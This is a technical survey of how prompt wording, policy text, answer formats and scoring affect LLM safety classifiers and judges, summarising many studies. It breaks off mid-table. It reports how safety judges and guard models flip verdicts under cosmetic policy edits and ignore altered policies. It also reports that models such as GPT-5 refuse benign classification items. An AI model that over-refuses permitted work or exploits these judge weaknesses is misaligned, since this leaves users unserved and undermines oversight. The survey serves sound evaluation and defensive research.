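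A persona goes further, because it asks the model to judge as a particular kind of person would. That may change whose standard of harm applies, which makes it more like a new policy than a paraphrase. The evidence on personas is mixed:

- Demographic personas improved the classification of hate speech in tests of three models by Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*. They also made the models' explanations worse. The models flagged too much text with or without a persona, and their answers did not match those of the real groups.
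- *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) scored models on how well they predicted what members of a given group find offensive. Naming the group in the prompt usually helped, but it made predictions worse for Hispanic women and had little effect for Native men.
- Political personas hardly changed average accuracy in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy in detecting hate speech was 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one.
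- Personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types changed many hate speech verdicts in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), and different personas disagreed with one another.

The last two results are compatible because the political personas' score is an average, so a persona that flags more could cancel out one that flags less. An operator who wants a single standard for all users gains little from adding a persona. Someone who wants to know how a particular group would see a text would do better to check the answers against labels from that group.

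### Layout and the amount of detail

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023), an early paper on layout, studied features such as spacing and punctuation that should not affect the answer. Much of the advice on layout and roles dates from models of that period or earlier.

Çelebi and Penczynski tested such advice on newer models in their study of messages from economics experiments. They varied the role and the wording, and switched between markdown and plain text and between bullet lists and prose. None of these changes significantly affected the accuracy of GPT 5.4, and the effects on the smaller GPT 5.4-nano were marginal. The two Qwen 3.5 models were more sensitive, but a change that improved accuracy in one case reduced it in another. Choosing between bullets and prose is therefore not a dependable way to improve a classifier.

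Sensitivity to wording seems to come mainly from small models and from prompts that give too little detail about the task. Prompting with the full instructions written for human annotators produced 82–88% agreement with human labels across the three tasks. Large models benefited from the detail, but small ones gained little and sometimes did worse.

This result and Zhang's are compatible if wording matters most when the instructions don't determine the answer. They appear to conflict because Sonnet 4.6 is a large model and all 12 of its prompts defined harm, but the definition was little help with copyright, where most of the swing occurred. Adding a clear rule on copyright to the 12 prompts would test this explanation directly. The economics messages were also probably less ambiguous than the copyright replies, since Çelebi and Penczynski had left out messages the annotators disagreed on.

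More detail does not help every judge of harmful content either. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared five designs for a judge prompt:

- a basic prompt that asks for the verdict and then an explanation
- the same prompt with the explanation first
- a prompt with detailed criteria, including a rule that a refusal is acceptable and a rule that good intentions don't excuse harmful information
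- the detailed criteria with worked examples, which the paper calls "chain of thought"
- the detailed criteria with an instruction to write its own answer to the user's question first and compare the two

The study started with 37 models and 534 items labelled by one person. Of these, 416 concerned undesirable content such as harmful advice, illegal activity and personal information, and the rest tested truthfulness and similarity of meaning. It excluded seven models that could not reliably produce the required answer format. On a smaller set of items, the basic prompt that asked for the verdict first did slightly worse than the one that asked for the explanation first. The prompt that asked the judge to write its own answer gave worse and less consistent results than the other detailed prompts, although it produced longer outputs.

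Biskupski and Kleber then tested the three remaining designs on all the items with the 12 best models. GPT-4o reached the highest F1, 0.96, with detailed criteria and examples. Models with at least 32 billion parameters also did best with the more complex prompts. Most smaller models did better with the basic prompt or with criteria alone, as did GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither of those two simpler designs was clearly better than the other.

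The top score is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the models and prompts partly on the same items as the final test. The labels also came from a single annotator, which favours judges that share that person's view of harm. The finding that the best amount of detail depends on the model is easier to trust, since it agrees with the results on economics messages. But the models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, and the 32-billion threshold may no longer hold.

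Asking the models to review their own answers lowered F1 for nearly every combination of model and prompt. In a second call, six of the models received the original task and their first answer, with an instruction to correct any errors. F1 fell by about 0.01 for GPT-4o and by more for the smallest models.

### Rewording the policy

The policy is usually the longest part of a classifier prompt, and operators edit it often, sometimes only to make it clearer. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured the effect of such edits. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had acted safely under a written policy. A language model rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect its meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions from the individual rules to a section at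 the front. Three people checked the rewrites and passed only those that they all agreed preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold.

They also ran the unchanged prompt three times and subtracted the flip rate between those runs from the flip rate between policies. The result is the excess flip rate:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flip after rewriting}) - P(\text{flip on rerunning})$$

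The table shows these rates along with the effect of a real change, in which a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

| Judge | Flips on rerunning | Excess flips, all three rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
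| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

For three of the four smaller models, rewriting the policy changed significantly more verdicts than rerunning the original. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. In one case, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in all the initial runs, but safe once the exceptions were moved to the front, although none of them applied. The figures for Gemini exclude many rewrites for which it returned malformed output. Counting every such failure as a changed verdict would raise its overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

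GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model in the test, showed no excess flips. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31% of its flips were on clear-cut items after a rewrite that kept the meaning. However, random variation would produce about the same figure. Three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, and half of the items in the main sample for this analysis were clear-cut, so about 30% of flips would fall into this group if they were spread evenly.

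Their broader conclusion, that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength", is also overstated. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32–71% of verdicts, while cosmetic rewrites added at most 10.4 points to the flip rate (for changes in sentence structure with Gemini) and usually far less. The judges clearly responded more to meaning than to wording. Even so, an editor who tidies up a policy may change several verdicts in a hundred.

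Results for one policy may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess among the four smaller models under the first policy and the highest under the second. Inserting version numbers and review notes unrelated to the rules into the policy changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, although some of these changes must be ordinary variation between runs.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, found similar results for nine frontier models. Its tests repeated the prompt, added a random string to it, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, the share of changed verdicts ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be lower.

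### Changing the policy

A judge could pass every test of rewording by ignoring the policy altogether. The five judges above did not ignore it, since many of their verdicts changed when the policy switched from strict to lenient, almost always in the right direction, from unsafe to safe. The number of changes may still have been wrong. Human annotators had labelled the items under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the main sample was built so that these labels differed on half of them. If the items in this test had the same mix and the policies matched the annotators' standards, about 50% of verdicts should have changed. Claude Haiku's 32% would then be too few and DeepSeek's 70.5% too many.

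Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, could count the required changes more directly. Professional annotators had recorded each prompt's sensitive topic, if any, and whether the prompt only sought or gave neutral information. From these records, the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy based on topic and severity. They tested 13 judges, including three guard models, with two altered policies. One made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources.

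The new policies required changing more than 15% of the labels on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average. Leaving the policy out made almost no difference to accuracy under the original policy. These results suggest that the judges mostly relied on an idea of harm from their training, which happened to match the original policy.

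The comparison of 5% with 15% probably overstates the failure somewhat. The safe prompts closely resembled unsafe ones, and a judge that had wrongly flagged many of them under the original policy would have had fewer verdicts to change under the stricter one. But accuracy fell by up to 0.15 under the new policies, so the judges' original verdicts did not all already fit those policies.

To check whether the judges had understood the instructions, Alloula and colleagues tried an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it to texts about sport and other harmless subjects with more than 95% accuracy, although the guard models Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard did much worse. The researchers then applied the same policy to the original multilingual prompts, none of which mentioned sport, so even the harmful ones counted as safe. Most judges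 still followed the policy, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got 15–45% of these items wrong. The difficulty therefore seems to arise mainly when a policy contradicts what a model has learned about harm.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" may themselves call up that learned idea. When the researchers described the task as sorting texts into categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. Under the policy on self-harm and sexual content, this raised balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on harmful items and the accuracy on harmless ones, so guessing gives 50%.)

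Neutral labels improved balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by a few points. But when the task was to judge replies under the stricter policy, they lowered it in one comparison from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing. Some of the benefit may come from clearer rules rather than the labels themselves, because the new prompt also spelled out what belonged in categories 1 and 2 for nearly every topic. The original prompt described levels of severity and left the judge to work out the label.

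Alloula and colleagues also tested three paraphrases of their prompt that kept the definitions and the answer format. Most judges' accuracy stayed about the same. Individual judgements can change without affecting overall accuracy, but this result makes it unlikely that the judges were simply reacting to new wording when the policies were altered.

The two studies of policy changes seem to disagree about how readily judges follow a new policy. One likely reason is that they changed the policy in different ways. Moving from a strict policy to a lenient one keeps the usual idea of harm and changes only how serious a case must be to count as harmful, whereas declaring all self-harm content safe contradicts that idea. The studies also used different texts and models, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Among the 13 judges, GPT-5.2 was consistently one of the most responsive to altered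 policies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the least. Responsiveness was not clearly related to accuracy under the original policy, so benchmark scores would not have predicted this difference.

Judges responded more to new facts about a text. On a set of 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average. Irrelevant explanations had little effect. If a classifier misses harmful messages because they use slang that is new to it, defining the slang in the prompt may well fix the problem.

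## The form of the answer: labels, categories and JSON

The last part of a classifier prompt sets the form of the answer. That form determines which verdicts the model can give, whether a program can read them, and whether any written reasoning comes early enough to affect them. The table lists the usual formats.

| Format | What the model produces | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "safe" or "unsafe" | Borderline items have no label, and the model may write something else |
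| Yes or no | An answer to a question such as "Is this harmful?" | Some models lean towards one answer |
| Categories | One or more names from a list of harms, or "none" | Some harms fit no category and others fit several |
| Three levels | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" | The operator still has to decide what to do with the middle level |
| JSON, a text format for data | Named fields, such as a verdict, a category and a rationale | The syntax can break, and the fields can contradict one another |
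| Classification head | A number for each label and no text | Changing the labels means retraining |

Models don't always give a one-word answer, even when told to. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) told the general-purpose model Ministral 3 8B to answer with exactly one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Its answer contained neither word for 2.6% of the prompts from Aegis 2.0, a labelled safety dataset, and for 12.1% of a collection of prompts from online forums. The user's message contained only the prompt being judged, so the model may sometimes have responded to it instead of judging it.

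Categories let an operator treat harms differently, for example by answering a message about self-harm with a helpline and blocking a request for help with fraud. The guard model Qwen3Guard writes a safety label and a category, and it also marks whether a reply is a refusal. Programs extract these lines by matching text patterns, as *SalamahBench* (2026) does. Qwen3Guard names most categories accurately but is less accurate on copyright, which is rare in its data.

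A classification head is a small layer that converts the model's internal state into one number per label. It always outputs these numbers, so it cannot refuse or produce broken text. One version of Qwen3Guard has two heads, one for safety and one for category, and applies them after every token of a reply, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through.

### Two labels or three

With only two labels, the model has to assign one of them to every borderline item, and the operator cannot tell which verdicts were close. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy.

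The "controversial" label reflects disagreement between models, not between people. The Qwen team split its training data in half and trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked items as "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The team's report gives conflicting accounts of which ratio makes a model stricter, but the method works either way.

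The operator can count "controversial" as unsafe ("strict mode" in the report) or as safe ("loose mode"). The following table uses invented numbers for 1,000 messages.

| | Labelled safe | Labelled controversial | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful messages | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 900 harmless messages | 846 | 45 | 9 |

In loose mode the classifier flags 70 harmful and 9 harmless messages, so recall is 70%, the FPR is 1% and precision is 89%. In strict mode it also flags the 65 controversial messages in the middle column, which raises recall to 90% and the FPR to 6% but lowers precision to 63%. Strict mode can only add flags, so it never lowers recall or the FPR. An operator could also send the controversial messages to human reviewers, an option that a two-label classifier doesn't offer.

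On *BELLS-O*, strict mode raised Qwen3Guard's recall without adding any false alarms. But that test set contains no borderline messages, which are most likely to receive the middle label.

The Qwen team's own tests include more permissive datasets and a version of the 4-billion-parameter model trained without the middle label. The table gives F1 in percent for users' messages.

| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
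|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Loose mode did much better than strict mode on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, whose annotators were more permissive, and much worse on Aegis. The two-label model scored between the two modes on all three datasets, as one would expect if it labelled some borderline items harmful and others harmless.

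No single rule for the middle label, "controversial", suits both datasets. The F1 scores put bounds on the share of controversial items that each dataset labels harmful, because flagging these items too, as strict mode does, moves F1 towards twice that share. On ToxicChat, strict mode lowered F1 to 66.2%, so fewer than 34% of the controversial messages were labelled harmful. On Aegis, it raised F1 to 90.9%, so more than 45% were.

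Choosing the better mode for each test set also raises the published averages. On English messages, the report gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 90.0 calculated this way. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the rival guard PolyGuard-Qwen. An operator who knows the policy and picks the mode to fit it may get the benefit, but one who must choose without labelled examples probably won't get all of it. The choice mattered much less for replies, where the fixed modes averaged 83.6 and 82.4 and picking the better one for each test set gave 83.9.

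The meaning of the middle label can also vary by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test set, the larger model's F1 for English messages was 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. For Arabic messages it was 88.4 and 43.5. The model must therefore have given the middle label to much of the harmful Arabic text, so an operator who chose loose mode after testing in English would miss far more harmful text in Arabic than in English.

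### How constrained decoding forces a label

An operator can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which a program restricts the tokens that the model can produce. It works in four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
2. The program sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero. This is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
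4. It picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ the model's original probability for token $t$, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p_A(t)=\frac{p(t)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{s\in A}p(s)$$

For JSON, the set of allowed tokens changes at each step. For example, the first token may have to be an opening brace, and the value of the "verdict" field may have to be one of the labels.

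Suppose a model reads a message about mixing household cleaners and would most likely refuse to discuss it, but is only allowed to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") | 0.60 | 0 |
| "It" (the start of "It depends on the purpose") | 0.15 | 0 |
| "unsafe" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
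| "safe" | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Under the constraint, the model labels the message "unsafe" four times out of five, although it would usually have refused or hedged otherwise. The output looks like any other verdict. Only $Z$ shows the difference. It is 0.25 here and would be close to 1 for a model that would almost always have given a label without the constraint.

*Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling for Grammar-Constrained Text-to-SQL* (2026) explains that rescaling cannot change the ranking of the allowed tokens. "Unsafe" was four times as probable as "safe" before masking and remains so afterwards. The paper also describes a more serious fault, in which the allowed set leaves out correct answers. Its grammar for database queries rejected some valid, correct queries. A classifier would have the same problem if its policy defined a category that was missing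 from the list of allowed labels.

A model may not use an option to decline even when it has one. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested small Qwen3 models that had to choose one of ten software tools or answer "None" when no tool fitted. The prompt and the output constraint both allowed "None", but the constrained models correctly declined less often than unconstrained ones in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. The constraint also limited the answer to one line, and in some cases this limit caused the drop. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the rate of correct declining by 20.0 points, while restricting the tokens raised it again by 19.5.

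Choosing a tool is only loosely similar to judging harm, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. But an operator who adds "unclear" to the allowed labels should check how often the model uses it with and without the constraint.

### Whether a fixed format costs accuracy

Worries about fixed formats date back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Asking for JSON or enforcing it often lowered accuracy on maths and other reasoning tasks. On classification tasks, enforced JSON gave results comparable to free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. One of those classification tasks was identifying stereotypes, which is similar to judging harm.

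Later studies tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for a format lowered six open-weight models' scores on maths, science and logic by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when asked for a format. Enforcing an unusual format could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points in maths with enforced XML, another data format, but none with enforced JSON.

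*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a fact-extraction test, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. The effect evidently depends on the model and the software, so an average from other models is a poor guide to how enforcement will affect a particular classifier.

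Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcing a format does not itself make the correct answer less likely when the prompt, the expected format and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Their proof follows from the formula above. If the format allows the correct answer, masking divides that answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. Their experiments on maths and letter puzzles agree with this.

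The proof assumes that all incorrect answers are equally bad, which is reasonable in maths but not always in moderation. Masking removes refusals and hedges, so if the message about cleaners is in fact safe, the chance of the correct label rises from 5% to 20%, but the chance of the wrong label rises from 20% to 80%. This is worse for an operator who would have sent the refusals and hedges to a reviewer.

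Alderete and colleagues ran a direct test on harmful prompts, giving Ministral 3 8B the same instructions in two conditions. In the first, the model wrote its answer freely. In the second, the program compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and chose the more probable label, which has the same effect as constrained decoding when each label is one token. In a third condition, the instructions instead asked for the verdict followed by a one-sentence reason.

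| Answer | Aegis 2.0, balanced accuracy | WildJailbreak, balanced accuracy | ToxicChat, balanced accuracy | OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, written freely | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |
| Forced choice of two words | 78.9% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 2.6% |
| One word, then a reason | 77.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 2.0% |

Forcing a choice helped most on the datasets where free answers most often lacked a label. Answers without a label, which the researchers scored as wrong, made up 2.6% of free answers on Aegis 2.0, 3.5% on ToxicChat and almost none on the other two datasets. If the other verdicts stayed the same, forcing a choice turned about four fifths of these failures on Aegis 2.0 into correct verdicts. For this model, the forced choice therefore mostly recovered judgements that the free answers had failed to state.

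### Verdict first or reason first

A rationale written after the verdict cannot influence it, so a prompt that seems to ask for reasoning can get a direct verdict if the verdict field comes first. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reason in every reply to a letter puzzle.

Zhang's judge prompts asked for a verdict and a rationale, listed in that order. If the judge wrote them in that order without reasoning beforehand, the rationales did not affect the verdicts. The claim-by-claim prompts also asked for a list of claims, and the same applies to that list if the judge wrote it after the verdict.

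In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, asking for the verdict first did slightly worse than asking for the explanation first. Asking Ministral for a reason after the verdict lowered its balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised harmful requests, from 77.7% to 73.2%. The request could have changed the verdicts because it was in the prompt from the start, but the reason itself came too late to affect them. Unreadable answers don't explain the drop, because they were equally rare with and without the request.

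A reason written after the verdict is also weak evidence that the verdict is right. Alderete and colleagues trained a program to predict Ministral's verdict from its reason alone, after hiding the words that named the label. The program succeeded 97.5% of the time, although more than a fifth of Ministral's verdicts were wrong. The reasons nearly always supported the verdict, whether or not it was correct.

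### Heads, written verdicts and reasons in training

In their main experiment, Alderete and colleagues compared answer formats in small models trained as classifiers. They trained a 400-million-parameter text-generating model on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0 in three formats: a classification head, a one-word verdict, and a one-word verdict followed by a sentence explaining it. Ministral had written the explanations after seeing the human labels.

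Models were trained on each format in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters, while LoRA, which needs less computing power, leaves them fixed and trains about 8 million added ones. The results are averages over 15 training runs, or nine for the format with reasons.

| Format | Training | Aegis 2.0, balanced accuracy | WildJailbreak, balanced accuracy | OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged |
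|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Classification head | Full | 80.8% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Verdict | LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 66.0% |
| Verdict | Full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| Verdict, then reason | LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
| Verdict, then reason | Full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 34.2% |

On Aegis 2.0, models that predicted the label with a classification head and models that wrote it as a word differed by less than a point in accuracy, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Adding a reason raised accuracy by 4.0 points with LoRA and by 1.3 points with full fine-tuning, though the confidence interval for the 1.3-point gain just includes zero.

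The model gave its verdict before the reason, so the reason can only have helped during training. To find out why, the researchers replaced the reason with other text when training the LoRA version. A fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain. A reason written for a different prompt with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and one written for any other prompt kept 42%. The extra length alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, and part of the gain depends on the reason fitting the particular prompt.

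The size of the gain from adding reasons is less certain. Halving LoRA's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, raised the verdict-only version's score to 80.4%. The version with reasons scored only 2.3 points higher than that, but the researchers did not retrain it at the lower rate.

All the trained models did badly on text unlike their training data. OR-Bench's harmless prompts are written to look harmful, much like the question about household cleaners, and even the best version in the table flagged 29% of them. Ministral, which was not trained for the task, flagged less than 3%. Changing the threshold would not have solved this, because the models with heads still flagged 30–87% of these prompts when the researchers set their thresholds to match Ministral's recall. Ministral is about 20 times larger and belongs to another model family, so its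 advantage can't be attributed to the answer format.

### Outputs without a verdict

Parse failures made up 3.6% to 5.4% of the outputs for each of Zhang's prompts, and 4.6% overall. Leaving them out gives an average harmful rate of about 12%. Counting them all as safe would lower that to 11.6%, and counting them all as harmful would raise it to 16.2%. That range is wider than the average effect of either the expert role or the grading method in the same experiment. For GPT-4.1's replies, counting the failures as harmful raised the swing across prompts from 2.1 to 5.5 points.

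When there are human labels, the choice affects recall and the FPR separately. Let $U_h$ be the number of harmful items without a readable verdict and $U_s$ the number of harmless ones. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP+wU_h}{TP+FN+U_h}\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP+wU_s}{FP+TN+U_s}$$

where $w$ is 0 if such outputs count as safe and 1 if they count as unsafe. Treating them as missing removes $U_h$ and $U_s$ from the formulas altogether.

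In an invented example with the same 4.6% failure rate as Zhang's, the classifier flags 72 of 100 harmful messages, clears 18 and gives no verdict on 10. Of 900 harmless messages, it flags 18, clears 846 and gives no verdict on 36.

| Outputs without a verdict count as | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 80% | 2.1% | 80% |
| Safe | 72% | 2.0% | 80% |
| Unsafe | 82% | 6.0% | 60% |
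| Wrong | 72% | 6.0% | 57% |

Counting failures as unsafe triples the false positive rate, because failures on harmless messages are twice as common as ordinary false alarms. Counting failures as wrong gives both the worse recall and the worse false positive rate. Only researchers can treat failures as missing, since a live service has to let the message through, block it or check it again.

Ministral's false positive rate on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, was also higher when the researchers counted unreadable answers as errors (6.9%) than when they left them out (3.9%).

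Some failures come from the parser rather than the model. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), GPT-4o wrapped its JSON in the markers used to display computer code, so a strict parser accepted none of its outputs. A more tolerant parser recovered answers that were 95.7% accurate. JSON isn't always easier for a program to read than prose. In an experiment on approving or denying requests in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a program could extract the decision from all of the free-text answers but only 96% of the JSON ones.

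Refusals need to be counted separately because they are concentrated on particular kinds of text. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested hate speech detection on items that combined images and text, and GPT-5 refused 22% of them. It often refused items that contained a hateful symbol or phrase but were not hateful as a whole, such as satire or condemnation of hate. Counting refusals as unsafe would turn these into false alarms, while counting them as safe would let through the hateful items that it also refused. When the researchers recast the task as weighing evidence in a debate, refusals fell to 6.5%.

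A refusal can also look like a technical fault. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which asked models to repeat text on sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's service often returned an "invalid request" error with the message "Content Exists Risk", although the request was correctly formed. A program that discards failed requests would remove these items from the results, and the classifier's measured recall would cover only the texts that the service processed.

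## Turning an answer into a score and a threshold

A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has one recall and one false positive rate, and its operator can change them only by rewriting the prompt or switching models. The balance between the two rates varies widely across models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven datasets, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

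A score lets the operator choose a threshold for each model, such as a higher one for Llama or a lower one for OLMo. Scores also show which items a person should check. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Gemma 2 9B was least confident, the model's error rate fell from 17.3% on all the items to 8.4% on the remaining half.

### Recall at 1% FPR

Each threshold $t$ gives one recall and one FPR. Recall at 1% FPR is the best recall available without flagging more than 1% of harmless items:

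$$\max_{t}\ \text{recall}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{FPR}(t)\le 0.01$$

Suppose the classifier is allowed to flag 50 of 5,000 harmless test items. The experimenter ranks the harmless items by score, sets the threshold just above the 51st highest score, and counts how many harmful items exceed it. The result depends only on the top of the ranking. A classifier can separate most harmful items from most harmless ones and still do badly if a few dozen harmless items have very high scores.

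A threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages in one dataset may flag a different share in another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. For a threshold to be useful in practice, operators have to set it using their own service's traffic.

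### Reading a score from the label's probability

The token score is the probability that the model gives to the harmful label. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, obtained it in four steps:

1. They gave the model the prompt and the item, and added the start of the answer up to the point where the label belongs. For a JSON answer, this text was `{"classification": "`.
2. They read the model's values for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token, without letting it write anything.
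3. They normalised the two probabilities so that they added up to 1.
4. They compared the probability of "Unsafe" with a threshold.

If the prompt asks for reasoning, the model writes it first and the experimenter adds the start of the label afterwards.

A model first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the logits of "Unsafe" and "Safe", and $p_u$ and $p_s$ their probabilities, the score is

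$$s=\frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}=\frac{p_u}{p_u+p_s}$$

Suppose that for the question about household cleaners, the model gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.27, "Safe" 0.63 and all other tokens together 0.10. The score is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30. Choosing the more probable label is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, so the model would answer "Safe". An operator who sets the threshold at 0.25 would flag the message. A message with a score of 0.001 would also get the label "Safe", so the label alone doesn't show how close a message was to the threshold.

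The normalisation is the same as in constrained decoding, so the score means little if the model would nearly always have refused to answer. Chegini and colleagues report that the two probabilities usually added up to nearly 1 before normalisation.

*TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local language use, uses a simpler calculation with Llama Guard. The score is the first output token's probability if that token is "unsafe", and 1 minus its probability if it is "safe". In the example, this gives 0.37 instead of 0.30, because it counts the other tokens' 0.10 probability as "unsafe". The difference should be negligible for a guard model that almost always outputs one of its two labels.

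### Long labels and hidden probabilities

Some labels span several tokens. If the model's vocabulary splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the probability of the label is the product

$$p(\text{unsafe})=p(\text{un})\times p(\text{safe}\mid\text{un})$$

The first token alone is usually enough if the two labels start with different tokens and few other likely answers start with either one. It can't distinguish the labels if both start with the same token, as "harmful" and "harmless" would if the tokenizer split off "harm". The experimenter then has to read the probabilities one token later or choose other labels.

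Single letters avoid the problem but can introduce a bias. Hu used "(A)" for flagging an item and "(B)" for letting it through, then swapped the letters for four models on three datasets. In four of the 12 combinations, the swap changed which kind of error was more common. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, it cut the share of items OLMo wrongly let through from 80% to 2% but raised its FPR from 3% to 73%. Anyone who uses letters should test both assignments.

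Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. Hu could not get them for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, for example. One substitute is to run the prompt several times and use the share of "unsafe" answers as the score, though five runs allow only six possible scores. Another is to ask the model how confident it is.

### Token scores against stated confidence

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its answer. It usually refers to the chosen label, so the operator has to convert it. "Unsafe" with a confidence of 92 becomes a harm score of 92, and "safe" with a confidence of 92 becomes a harm score of 8.

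Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to label examples from nine safety datasets and output a confidence number from 0 to 100. They ran it with its built-in reasoning ("thinking") off and on, and compared the confidence numbers with token scores from the same prompts. The table gives recall at 1% FPR for four of the datasets and the weighted average for all nine.

| Dataset | Token score, thinking off | Stated confidence, thinking off | Token score, thinking on | Stated confidence, thinking on |
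|---|---|---|---|---|
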